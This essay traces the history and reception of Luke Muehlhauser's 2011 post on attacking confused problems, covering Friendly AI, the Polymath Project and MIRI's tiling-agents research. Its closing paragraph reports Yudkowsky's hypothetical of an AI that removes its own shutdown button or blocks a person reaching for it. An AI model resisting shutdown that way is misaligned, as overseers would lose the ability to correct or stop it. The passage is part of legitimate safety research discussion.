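# Luke Muehlhauser's "Hack Away at the Edges" and its advice on attacking confused problems

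## What the post argues and where it came from

*Hack Away at the Edges* is a short essay that Luke Muehlhauser posted on 1 December 2011 to LessWrong, a group blog about rationality whose readers also discussed the future of artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser advises people facing a problem so hard that they cannot see where to begin to work on smaller, neighboring questions that present methods can handle (edge problems, for short). He tells them to expect a solution, if there is one, only after many people have done this for a long time. He had in mind the problem of building an AI far more capable than people that reliably acts for human good. In 2011 the few researchers working on this problem called it Friendly AI. Most of that work is now called AI alignment.

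Muehlhauser was new to the field. He had studied psychology at university and taught himself philosophy and a good deal of science, he said in *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*. The Singularity Institute, a small Berkeley nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, hired him as a research fellow on 1 September 2011. He became its executive director two months later, as he announced in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, and held the post until Nate Soares took over in June 2015. He now leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy at the funder Coefficient Giving.

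The institute's idea of Friendly AI goes back to its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divided the job into three parts. Designers must keep an AI's goal intact while the AI rewrites itself, choose something good for it to do, and find a way of specifying goals that does not lead to human extinction once a powerful system pursues them. Yudkowsky called the last of these the hard part. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He ranked choosing a goal about midway in difficulty between the other two.

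Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was Yudkowsky's proposal for that choice. He explains it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends the idea to everybody. The AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, but only so far as those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky could not say how an AI would get from a human brain to an extrapolated wish. In his account, the AI takes what it knows about Fred, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition.

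Friendly AI counted as a confused problem and not merely a difficult one, in good part because nobody in 2011 could say precisely what a solution would consist of. A mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture at least knows what a proof would be. In an earlier essay, *Wrong Questions*, Yudkowsky had offered a test for the extreme case, which is that a question is probably a wrong one if you cannot even imagine a concrete state of the world that would answer it. He proposed dissolving such a question by finding out what in our thinking makes it seem like a question. Muehlhauser did not know whether Friendly AI was that sort of case. In *So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of open problems from about the same time, he asked whether Friendly AI and CEV are coherent ideas, and which problems resist exact statement because they are beyond repair and which only because nobody has had the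 right insight yet.

The difficulty had a practical side. One of the questions that readers of his *Q&A* voted up most was what he would say if someone as capable as the mathematician Terence Tao offered to work on Friendly AI full-time for free, and whether there were any known sub-problems to give that person.

### From a tip to an essay

The essay began as an addition to somebody else's list. Dai (2010), in *Tips and Tricks for Answering Hard Questions*, had collected seven pieces of advice on LessWrong:

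- don't stop at the first good answer;
- explore several approaches at once;
- trust your intuitions, but don't spend long arguing for them;
- "go meta", that is, ask how one should answer a question of this kind;
- dissolve the question, if it turns out to rest on a mistake;
- sleep on it;
- be ready to recognise a good answer when you see one.

When a reader asked Wei Dai what hard question he had answered this way, he named how probabilities can work in a multiverse where everything that can happen does happen somewhere. It had helped him most to go meta and look at where probability theory came from. He saw that gamblers had created it and that later writers had justified it through decision theory, so he started from decision theory himself.

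On 26 September 2011, less than a month into his research job, Muehlhauser posted *Hard problem? Hack away at the edges.* and offered "one more technique". Dai's tips are largely about how one person should handle the question itself, whereas Muehlhauser's is about leaving the question for a while and working near it with other people. He also seems to have had a rival method in mind, since he doubted that Friendly AI would be solved by a few clever people who "sit in silence and think real hard" over questions in decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral terms mean and whether there are moral facts). If anyone solved it, he wrote, it would be "dozens or hundreds of people hacking away at the tractable edges" of its sub-problems, with a lot of tedious work along the way. One reader of the December essay took this as a criticism of Yudkowsky, whose approach looked to that reader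 very much like sitting in silence and thinking hard.

The December essay reuses this passage and the paragraph on why working at the edges is useful, and adds new material around them. Muehlhauser opens with a long quotation about the Polymath Project, an open online collaboration among mathematicians, which he calls a microcosm of how intellectual progress happens. He adds the example of Thomas Edison, who built on the work of 22 earlier inventors of incandescent lamps and needed hundreds of adjustments to make his light bulb work well. He closes by urging readers to keep going, ask for help, try different tools and push harder wherever they seem to be making a little progress.

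He also left out material, which changes the tone. In September, just before the passage he reused, he had written that he doubted humanity would work out Friendly AI before going extinct, and that the whole idea "might be impossible or confused". The December text omits both remarks. It also omits the worked example of his own research, which is a pity because it is the only place where he shows what hacking at an edge looks like in day-to-day work.

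### The argument

Taken together, the two posts contain something like the following argument.

1. General histories compress time, and so they leave the impression that breakthroughs come from sudden strokes of insight.
2. Anyone who reads a history of one particular breakthrough finds something messier. Many investigators build on earlier work, take wrong turns, propose ideas and discard them, and slowly crowd in on the solution until one of them reaches it.
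3. Almost every problem that people have solved once looked impossible, and they once posed it as a wrong question.
4. So the fact that a problem looks impossible or badly posed today is no reason to give it up, if it matters enough.
5. When a problem is sufficiently hard, work at its edges may be about all that anyone can do.
6. Friendly AI is that hard. If people solve it, they will do so by working at its edges in large numbers.

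Muehlhauser states step 4 less bluntly, telling the reader to "take heart". The step needs some care because step 3 is only about solved problems. Perpetual motion also looked impossible for centuries, and it is impossible. To be optimistic about a particular problem, one would need to know what share of impossible-looking problems people later solved, and a list of successes doesn't show that. Step 3 does support the weaker claim that looking impossible is not proof of being impossible, which is enough to justify trying.

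Step 5 rests on the situation of a person who cannot yet make a plan, and does not follow from the history. Muehlhauser writes in September that one wants to be strategic, but a problem can be too hard even to think about strategically, which leaves the person trying to plan going in circles. He offers edge work as a way out and gives three reasons to expect it to help. Poking at a problem in many places shows where progress is possible and where it is not. Regular contact with the problem from different sides trains one's intuitions about how to solve it. And what one learns in one field sometimes helps in another.

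In September, Muehlhauser gives a further reason, which explains why the work needs many people. He warns against thinking for three months and writing nothing down because the result is not quite right. Most of what a person produces on a hard problem will be wrong, including how they frame it. But he considers mistakes useful if people publish them, because somebody else may know how to repair the error or may connect a misguided idea with something its author doesn't know.

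### Four probes into human values

The worked example in the September post is Muehlhauser's account of his own first steps. He saw no clear path to a solution, but he saw a lot of apparently relevant research around the edges, especially on what he called friendliness content, meaning what an AI would have to value to count as friendly. He chose that part because his background was in metaethics. Four times, he took one piece of the problem, asked who already studied it under another name, read what they knew, and looked for anything useful.

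Friendliness content is about human values, so Muehlhauser asked who studies those besides philosophers. Economists and neuroscientists do, and he found that their shared field, neuroeconomics, was far more advanced than he had realised and that almost nobody working on Friendly AI had mentioned it. In the MIRI interview he reports some of the results. Neuroscientists had located neurons that seem to encode how much value a person expects from each action they are considering, and had learned that the brain updates these values using temporal difference reinforcement learning, a type of algorithm first discovered in computer science. The brain also appears to encode expected value cardinally, with magnitudes and not just a ranking. He took this to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable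 conditions. But cardinal values avoid the theorem only if there is also some way to compare one person's magnitudes with another's, and the neurons he describes do not provide one. He added that only time would tell whether the neuroeconomics was relevant.

The second probe started from the assumption, made by some people working on metaethics and CEV, that humans share a concept of "ought", so that analyzing the concept would show what human values are. Muehlhauser asked whether anyone had studied what concepts are and how far different brains share them. Psychologists had, and their experiments were undermining the classical theories, to the point where some researchers concluded that concepts do not exist in any useful sense. If they are right, a whole approach to Friendly AI is in trouble, which suggests that a probe can be useful by ruling out an approach.

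For the third, he noticed that CEV requires a model of what people prefer. Economists build such models and call this choice modelling, for instance by measuring what people are willing to pay. AI programmers do something similar, called preference elicitation, when they design software that helps people make decisions. Some of these models can represent conflicting desires, which matters because human brains do not seem to hold a consistent set of preferences. But Muehlhauser says in *So You Want to Save the World* that these methods recover only a narrow range of preferences, such as those relevant to one decision, and Friendly AI would need something far more general.

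His last probe was into extrapolation, the step from what people want to what they would want if they knew more. The only people he could find working on this were philosophers, who discuss "ideal preference" or "full information" accounts of value. On these accounts, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed and thinking clearly. In the interview, he gives the example that he wants to eat salty food all day but rather wishes he didn't, and wouldn't want an AI to feed it to him. His summary of this literature in *So You Want to Save the World* was that philosophers had mainly shown that certain approaches fail, and that nobody had a method of extrapolating values that might plausibly work.

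None of this required genius, which was part of the appeal. One reader, who had assumed he was not clever enough to contribute, wrote that the September post gave him hope. Muehlhauser replied that he was not going to have the great insight either, but that he could spend a year just on the useful work he saw readily available. He asked for a volunteer to summarise the choice-modelling and preference-elicitation literature for people working on CEV, but added that he was very sceptical anyone would do it.

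### Two undefended steps

Muehlhauser hedges more than his title suggests. He says in both posts that working at the edges is not the only way to solve hard problems, and his claim about Friendly AI is always that *if* people can solve it, this is how. Still, his argument depends on two assumptions that he gives little support for.

One is that the pattern in step 2 is general. He tells readers to pick any breakthrough they think of as sudden and read a book about it, and he is confident they will find the pattern there. His evidence in December is the Polymath Project and the light bulb. Both had a clear test of success, since mathematicians can check a proof and anyone can see whether a lamp stays lit. A confused problem lacks such a test, so even if the pattern held for every case that has one, it might not carry over to Friendly AI.

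The other is that results at the edges add up. "Inch by inch, you make progress", he writes, which is true only if the steps lead towards the core problem, the part that must be solved for the whole to be solved. A commenter on the September post doubted this, saying that a lot of material seems relevant until you have studied the problem for a few years and learned that most of it is not. The commenter listed neuroscience, cognitive science and game theory among the fields that were mostly useless for friendliness content beyond the basics. Someone else replied that relevant work may also look irrelevant until you have spent years on it. In the interview, Muehlhauser allowed that understanding of Friendly AI was so primitive that nobody could be sure which fields would matter, and said that the only way to find out was to make incremental progress in those that seemed relevant. That is a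 fair reason for starting somewhere, but it doesn't ensure that the results will fit together, and all four of his probes fell within the choice of a goal, which Yudkowsky had not counted as the hard part.

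## Do breakthroughs come from many small steps?

Muehlhauser bases a general claim about intellectual progress mostly on one case, the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public, each adding small comments. He opened the discussion on 1 February. The participants wrote down their ideas as they had them, so anyone can still read the whole course of the work, including the wrong turns. Several groups of researchers have since studied the record to find out who did what.

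### The theorem

Gowers picked the density Hales-Jewett theorem. A 3-by-3 grid, as in tic-tac-toe, illustrates the problem, which is to fill as many cells as possible without completing a line. Each cell's label gives its row and column, so 12 is the second cell of the first row. A line is described by a label with an x in one or both places, where x runs through 1, 2 and 3. For example, 2x is the second row (21, 22, 23), x2 is the second column, and xx is the diagonal 11, 22, 33. There are seven lines, made up of the three rows, the three columns and this diagonal. The other diagonal does not count, because one number goes up along it while the other goes down.

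Each of the three rows needs at least one empty cell, so you can fill at most 6 of the 9 cells. You can fill six by leaving the diagonal empty, since every row and column then has a gap.

In three dimensions the labels have three digits and there are 27 cells, in four dimensions there are 81, and lines work the same way. According to the theorem, for any fixed share of the cells, even one percent or less, every set with at least that share contains a full line once the grid has enough dimensions. The same holds for grids of any width. In symbols, for every width *k* and every density δ > 0 there is a number *N* such that, in every dimension *n* ≥ *N*, any set of at least δ*k*ⁿ cells contains a line.

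Furstenberg and Katznelson proved this in 1991 with tools from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Their proof was difficult and gave no bound on how many dimensions are enough. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for grids of width three and sketched a way to get one. The group ended up proving the theorem for every width, by a different route, and published the result under the pseudonym Polymath (2009), in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*. The new proof also gives an explicit, though enormous, bound.

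### Did the easier problems help?

Nobody commented for seven hours after Gowers opened the discussion. Then Jozsef Solymosi, of the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier variant that he thought might shed light on the original problem. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, added a thought fifteen minutes later, and Terence Tao commented three minutes after that. Nielsen reports in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* that six people had written 24 comments by the end of the first day. Solymosi's variant is an edge problem in Muehlhauser's sense, and its clearest effect was to give people something to discuss.

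Within days, Tao started a second discussion, on his own blog, about a bigger edge problem. The task was to find the largest number of cells one can fill without filling a whole line, in a grid of width three with only a few dimensions. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath, 2010) reported that the answers for one to six dimensions are 2, 6, 18, 52, 150 and 450. The question was very workable because it had definite answers that computers could help to find.

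It is less clear whether this helped with the theorem. Those numbers are 67 percent of the grid in dimensions one through three, then 64, 62 and 62 percent in dimensions four through six. The theorem implies that the share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, but the same paper has a construction that fills at least a third of the cells in 100 dimensions. Small cases alone would hardly suggest that the theorem is true.

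The participants did look for a bridge. If you sort the cells by how many 1s, 2s and 3s their labels contain, and lay out the groups as points in a triangle, the three cells of any line fall into three groups that form a smaller triangle pointing the same way. This connects the theorem to Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about how many points of a triangular grid one can keep without keeping all three corners of any such triangle. Every solution to the puzzle gives a set of cells with no line. In the 3-by-3 case, keeping only the three midpoints gives the six cells above. The participants then proposed a "hyper-optimistic" conjecture that, by a suitable weighted count, no set without a line can score higher than the best solution to the puzzle. If the conjecture had held for a given width, the theorem would have followed for that width. They found a counterexample at width four and left width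 three undecided.

Dyer had worked on this puzzle. Aron (2011) reported in *How to build the global mathematics brain* that it did not relate to the theorem in the way Dyer and others had suspected, but that exploring it let Dyer contribute significantly to the final proof. Aron does not explain how. In the published papers, the puzzle is used in the side project, where it supplies the constructions for width three. The Polymath paper with the main proof cites the side project for examples of large sets without a line, which limit how far anyone could improve the theorem. It does not cite the side project for a step in the argument.

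Making the grid narrower was more useful than lowering its dimension. The exact answer at width two has been known since Sperner's work in 1928, and the main paper says a short proof of his result considerably influenced its later arguments. Both simplifications looked sensible at the start, so the outcome fits Muehlhauser's advice to poke in many places. But it also means that a productive edge problem can contribute little to the problem next to it.

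### Who did the work

*Hack Away at the Edges* gives the figures of Michael Nielsen, a physicist who followed the project closely: 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments in 37 days. In *The Polymath project*, written ten days after Gowers announced success, Nielsen (2009) reports more than 1,000 comments across Gowers's and Tao's blogs, but only 23 people with a notable contribution on the project's timeline. Aron gives 39 contributors and 1,228 comments. The counts seem to stop at different dates, cover different discussions and use different definitions of a contribution. By any of these counts, the collaboration was large for mathematics but small for a crowd. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors and said he got "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

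The work was also unevenly spread, with six professional mathematicians doing most of it, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010). Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, mapped how the comments referred to one another and used the project's timeline of milestones to judge which ones mattered. They found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, yet almost everyone contributed something highly influential. In their review, *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) note that seniority, which Cranshaw and Kittur estimated from citation counts, was not related to the volume or importance of a person's comments. These findings are the best evidence for Muehlhauser's picture, but they are a little weaker than they sound, because a comment could count as important by drawing many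 replies, and an interesting mistake can do that too.

Work on harder problems seems to be concentrated among even fewer people. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the Polymath projects, which worked on research problems, with "mini-polymaths", in which people solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same open way. Dozens of people took part in both, so the comparison partly controls for who participated. Activity was substantially more concentrated among a few people on the research problems. If that trend continues, something as hard as Friendly AI would probably depend on fewer people than Muehlhauser suggested, although extrapolating from Olympiad problems to Friendly AI is highly speculative.

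Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five projects with between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10 percent of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In the fifth, the most active 20 percent did. The researchers also tried to measure innovation, using a dictionary of about 25,000 mathematical terms. They counted a post as innovative if its terms differed from those in the posts just before it and then appeared in later ones. By this measure, a single post from an occasional participant could redirect the work. But in the first project, which Muehlhauser relies on, the most active group produced more innovative posts than its share of the writing would predict. Occasional contributors were the main innovators only in Polymath5, which stopped without solving its problem.

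Polymath's small steps were partly a result of its rules, which is another reason not to treat the project as typical of how progress happens. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* recounts that Gowers asked people to avoid comments that needed working out on paper, and hoped for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". The project's success is good evidence that this way of working can succeed, but much weaker evidence that breakthroughs usually happen this way.

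### The projects that stalled

Most of the later projects did not repeat the success. Of the 16 numbered projects on the Polymath wiki, four are marked as having published results. Gargiulo and colleagues count six with peer-reviewed publications, apparently by adding Polymath5 and Polymath15. Publication is also a generous test of success, since Polymath4 published a modest partial result without finding the faster method of generating prime numbers it was looking for. Stalled work sometimes proved useful later. Tao's 2015 solution of the Erdős discrepancy problem used results from Polymath5, which had been inactive since the end of 2012 or earlier.

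Pease and colleagues defend the format by saying that the failed projects did not find the necessary mathematical breakthrough. That may well be fair to the format, but it is awkward for Muehlhauser, because on his account the accumulated small steps are supposed to produce the breakthrough.

The history of Polymath8, an online project on the gaps between prime numbers, includes both small steps and large ones. Until 2013 nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang then proved it for a distance of 70,000,000. The Polymath8 group studied the parts of his argument and reduced the distance to 4,680 in a few months. James Maynard, working separately, found a simpler method that gave 600, and with his help the group reduced it to 246. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) gives the participants'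 accounts of this history.

The group achieved the largest numerical reduction, almost 15,000-fold, but each of its two phases began with a single author's new argument. Zhang revived and combined techniques that other number theorists had developed over decades, so the case supports Muehlhauser's claim that breakthroughs build on earlier work. It gives much weaker support to the idea that investigators make similar progress until one of them happens to solve the problem.

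Tao's recollections in the same paper help explain why the small steps went so well. Ten minutes of effort might lower the bound a little and briefly give him the world record. Everybody could tell whether an idea had helped by whether it lowered the bound, but people working on Friendly AI in 2011 had no such number to measure their progress.

Muehlhauser's other example, Edison's lamp, has a different weakness. One reader doubted that the Polymath method would suit inventions that somebody has to build, and another replied that light bulbs are the standard example of multiple discovery, where several people arrive at the same invention independently. The 22 earlier inventors make it unlikely that the world needed Edison in particular. But each of them could have solved most of the problem alone, so multiple discovery doesn't show that many people each supplied a piece. Another reader recalled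 Nikola Tesla's complaint about Edison's methods and thought that Edison relied on hard work to an extraordinary degree, even for a high achiever.

### The argument over talent

An early commenter on *Hack Away at the Edges*, whom others address as paper-machine, had taken part in Polymath. The commenter agreed with Muehlhauser's conclusion but thought Polymath was a poor example, because the fame and pull of Gowers and Tao had mostly sustained the project and one could easily read it as a story about a few great men. The commenter also considered it cherry-picking to quote a passage that featured Dyer, since most of the contributors who used their names had advanced training.

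Someone replied that Gowers and Tao's prestige might have worked as a "symmetry-breaker". Many places could have become the hub, and people went where they expected others to go. On this view, a famous host matters because he attracts participants, who can still do most of the mathematics. Paper-machine accepted the point about prestige but said that Gowers and Tao had also contributed substantially, with Gowers writing more of the numbered comments than anyone. Asked whether their mathematical talent had been critical, paper-machine said yes and added that later projects had struggled to finish without a particularly strong or famous mathematician at the center.

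Tao told Aron that a project's moderator does not have to be a leading mathematician, just someone willing to put in the time to keep the discussion coherent. But paper-machine was talking about the mathematics, not the moderating. Later measurements by Gargiulo and colleagues favor paper-machine's view, at least for the first project.

Another reader objected more harshly that most people are fooling themselves if they think they have anything to offer on the hardest problems, beyond taking mundane tasks off the hands of the few who do. Some commenters replied in defense of the mundane tasks. One, Louie, said that about 200 volunteers had offered to help the Singularity Institute, many of them with "anything", but that none was doing the search-engine work it most wanted done. Muehlhauser added that he could have written one to three more papers if he had not spent so much time moving boxes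 and furniture.

Other replies discussed the belief's effects. One reader thought that repeating it does damage because many very able people underestimate how unusual they are. Another called it perhaps the most damaging idea on LessWrong because it keeps away people who could have made useful contributions to AI safety. This reader argued that it would be better for many to try and a few to succeed. That argument is about expected value, so it can be right even if the harsh reader is right about most people. It depends on failed attempts using few resources, which is true when a moderator can skip a bad blog comment in seconds.

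The Polymath evidence does not settle how rare the necessary talent is, because the nonprofessionals cited as contributors were not a random sample of the public. Gowers told Scientific American that nonprofessionals had made "genuinely useful" contributions to later projects, and the examples were a teacher, a priest who had competed in Mathematical Olympiads as a boy, and a mathematics PhD working in computing.

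### A problem that somebody had already stated

Even if every Polymath project had succeeded, Muehlhauser's argument would still have a gap, because the density Hales-Jewett theorem was not a confused problem. It had an exact statement, and mathematicians had known since 1991 that it was true, so nobody risked spending months on something false or meaningless. Gowers also gave participants a plan of attack and 38 observations to start from. The problem was still hard, and he put the chance of success at "substantially less than 100%", but the participants always knew what they were looking for. Tao suggested in 2010 that even famous conjectures might suit the method less well, since experts already know which approaches fail. Friendly AI was even less like the Hales-Jewett problem, because part of the work was to find out what the question was.

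Results from 2026 weaken the claim that hard problems need many investigators. In August an internal OpenAI model solved ten open mathematical problems with about $2,000 worth of computation, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So a single system made headway on roughly one in eleven, without dozens of people working on each. The model had learned from mathematics written by many people, so the results don't weaken the part of Muehlhauser's claim about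 building on others. But a problem that somebody has stated precisely no longer always needs long work by many investigators. The results are weaker evidence about confused problems, because people had already turned each of the 4,000 into a question with a recognizable answer.

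## From confused questions to solvable ones: the advice at MIRI and beyond

Less than two months after the December 2011 essay, Muehlhauser published *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (January 2012), which continues the reading in neuroeconomics he had begun the year before. It links to the earlier essay and presents its finding as the sort of thing that hacking away at the edges can turn up.

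The finding concerns the model of people's preferences that CEV needs. Economists like to describe a chooser with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, so that the chooser always takes the option with the highest expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that choices must meet to fit such a function, and human choices violate them. Muehlhauser suggested that people might have a utility function all the same, hidden underneath. He relied on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who describes three systems in the brain that each put a value on the available options:

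- The model-based system works out what each action would lead to and values the outcome.
- The model-free system remembers how well an action has paid off before. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and somebody poisons the cheese, this system keeps favoring the lever.
- The Pavlovian system has hard-wired tendencies to approach some things and avoid others. In one experiment, animals kept walking towards food even though the experimenter had arranged for it to recede whenever they approached.

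All three systems contribute to the final choice, which would explain the inconsistency. Muehlhauser guessed that, on reflection, he would disown the second and third as evolved shortcuts. CEV could then extrapolate from the model-based system alone. He called this only a little promising, since nobody knew whether that system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was convenient. He imagined somebody jumping up afterwards to announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Another reader pointed out that a method of maximizing utility is not a utility function, and that three methods could maximize the same function. I think the Dayan passage Muehlhauser quotes supports this reader, because it is consistent with the three systems sharing one utility function and still choosing differently.

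If so, dropping two of them would leave a better calculator but wouldn't show what the values are. A third reader worried that planning captures what people want more than what they enjoy, so an AI might build a world that people want now but would later dislike.

### Replacing the question

In June 2013 Muehlhauser turned the advice into something closer to a method. His essay on the streetlight effect links to the 2011 post at the top of the page. The effect is named after a joke about a drunk man who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he probably dropped it across the street. Muehlhauser's cautionary example is a group of drugs that cardiologists adopted in the 1980s because they steadied heart-attack patients' heartbeats, which were easy to measure. In the early 1990s cardiologists found that patients on the drugs were, on average, a third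 as likely to survive.

He recommends starting under the light anyway. In the joke, searching there reveals almost nothing about where the wallet is, but in research it can produce clues that the researcher should then take into the dark. His example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that began with global health because the evidence was clearest there, even though its co-founder Holden Karnofsky suspected that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Even there, GiveWell found five errors in a spreadsheet behind a well-known estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of achieving the same benefit roughly a hundredfold. Muehlhauser thought GiveWell would have struggled to learn such lessons as clearly from, say, political activism.

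The essay also borrows the mathematician George Pólya's advice to people who cannot solve a problem, which is to try an easier, related one first. It also draws on the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that philosophy makes progress by "bait and switch," in which people replace an unanswerable question Q with a scientific or mathematical question Q′ that captures part of what they wanted to know, and try to answer that.

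Pólya's advice suits a problem that somebody has already stated, such as the density Hales-Jewett theorem. Aaronson's question substitution is for confused problems, and it adds a method the 2011 essay lacked for replacing a question that has no test of success with one that does. But Q′ covers only part of Q, and a vague Q leaves a lot of freedom in choosing Q′, as Wei Dai pointed out in reply.

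MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (November 2013), which also links to the 2011 post, describes where such substitutions should lead. Its model is the study of causes. For centuries philosophers argued over how we can learn what causes what, and some held that this requires experiments or is impossible. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observation alone is sometimes enough. For example, suppose two things are unrelated overall but become related once you look only at cases that share a third feature. Under Pearl's assumptions, that pattern counts against the third feature being a cause of either. Engineers then wrote software that draws such inferences in seconds.

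This is one success, picked with hindsight, so it doesn't show how often the path works. MIRI also gives an example of how it can go wrong. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers declared that it solved the problem of induction, but MIRI thought they were mistaken for fairly subtle reasons. MIRI thought people were good at turning math into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into math "without leaving anything out". It warned that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI.

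### An agent that must trust its successor

MIRI's main example of question substitution came from the first part of Yudkowsky's 2004 division. Here, Q is the question of how to ensure that an AI still serves its intended purpose after modifying itself many times. The researchers made Q precise in two steps.

First, they treated self-modification as building a new agent. An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor very similar to itself, with similar goals, which can approve another in turn, like a repeating pattern of floor tiles. Second, they allowed the agent to take an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action meets its goal. The question Q′ is then how such an agent can approve a successor that also reasons in T.

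The parent cannot check every action in advance, because a more capable successor will think of things that the parent has not. The parent knows only that the successor will act on proofs in T, so it needs to be able to infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has proved that this action is safe". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trusting later agents in this setting means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the parent needs T to prove □φ → φ for any statement φ that the successor might rely on.

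Löb's theorem makes this impossible. It applies to any formal system T of the usual kind that contains enough arithmetic to talk about its own proofs:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove that its proof of φ would be reliable only when it can prove φ anyway. Full self-trust is therefore disastrous:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ for every statement φ.
2. Then it does so when φ is the false statement 0 = 1.
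3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.

T is now inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that every action is safe. The agent's proofs would be worthless.

One way out is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor, by adding to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so an AI that rewrote itself many times would lose some of its reasoning power at each step.

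MIRI called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described it and found technical ways around it. They refined the work with Paul Christiano, Mihaly Barasz and others at two workshops. One of their constructions uses an endless sequence of formal systems, each of which can prove that the next is trustworthy, so the chain of successors need not stop. They considered this a partial answer. Their main results covered agents that reason by proof, with only a crude extension to probabilistic agents, and they left open how a self-modifying probabilistic agent should make decisions.

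Muehlhauser judged the substitution a success because it produced new theorems and at least three clearly defined problems. One is that new evidence can lower a probability but cannot undo a proof. He added that even after fully solving Q′, people would still have to check which parts of Q remained, unless the work had dissolved Q along the way.

The same theorem also helped with a different question, a fair example of Muehlhauser's claim that what one learns in one place can help in another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". A proof of φ would make both programs cooperate, so □φ → φ is true, and T can prove that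 it is. By Löb's theorem T proves φ, and they cooperate. Earlier programs of this type cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in code could prevent cooperation. MIRI credits Patrick LaVictoire and other workshop participants with turning most of Douglas Hofstadter's older philosophical idea of "superrationality" into math.

Progress on the original question was slower. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents tile. So twelve years later, researchers were making progress on Q partly by studying agents that do not face the obstacle.

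### Picked because people could work on it

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three outsiders: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and now the chief executive of Anthropic. In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Yudkowsky says that the Löbian obstacle is not a big obstacle to AI, and that the right theory might never run into it or it might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He valued it because it was crisp enough for other people to work on, and such problems were extremely hard to find. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had still assumed that any solution would have to overcome the obstacle.

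This is the 2011 advice in practice, but that isn't evidence that the essay caused the choice. Yudkowsky doesn't mention the essay when he explains his choice. The two essays of 2013 show that Muehlhauser and MIRI described the research in terms of the advice, which is a weaker kind of influence. Yudkowsky also had a reason besides tractability for choosing the general topic. He expected about 10 percent of the work on Friendly AI to go into how an AI acquires its values, and 90 percent into building the rest so that this part keeps working through self-improvement. CEV, the subject of Muehlhauser's early probes, was by then "kind of already off to the side" because it was too difficult.

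Finding a good Q′ took a lot of work. Yudkowsky thought stating the Löbian obstacle had been perhaps half of the research on it. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014), he says MIRI has to get problems 50 or 80 percent solved before it can hand them to anyone else. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description would be enough, since academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Steinhardt was much more excited about a different problem, how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a utility function it does not start out knowing. Yudkowsky could state problems in that area, but none as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

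The two of them then tried to state a problem precisely on the spot. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that modifies itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that reads a digit every thousand steps or so and halts if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine and not the mind running on it, and that the mind would build itself another machine without the button as soon as it could. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that gets as much utility as possible while always obeying the shutdown signal. Yudkowsky replied that this agent would block your hand when it saw you reaching for the button.

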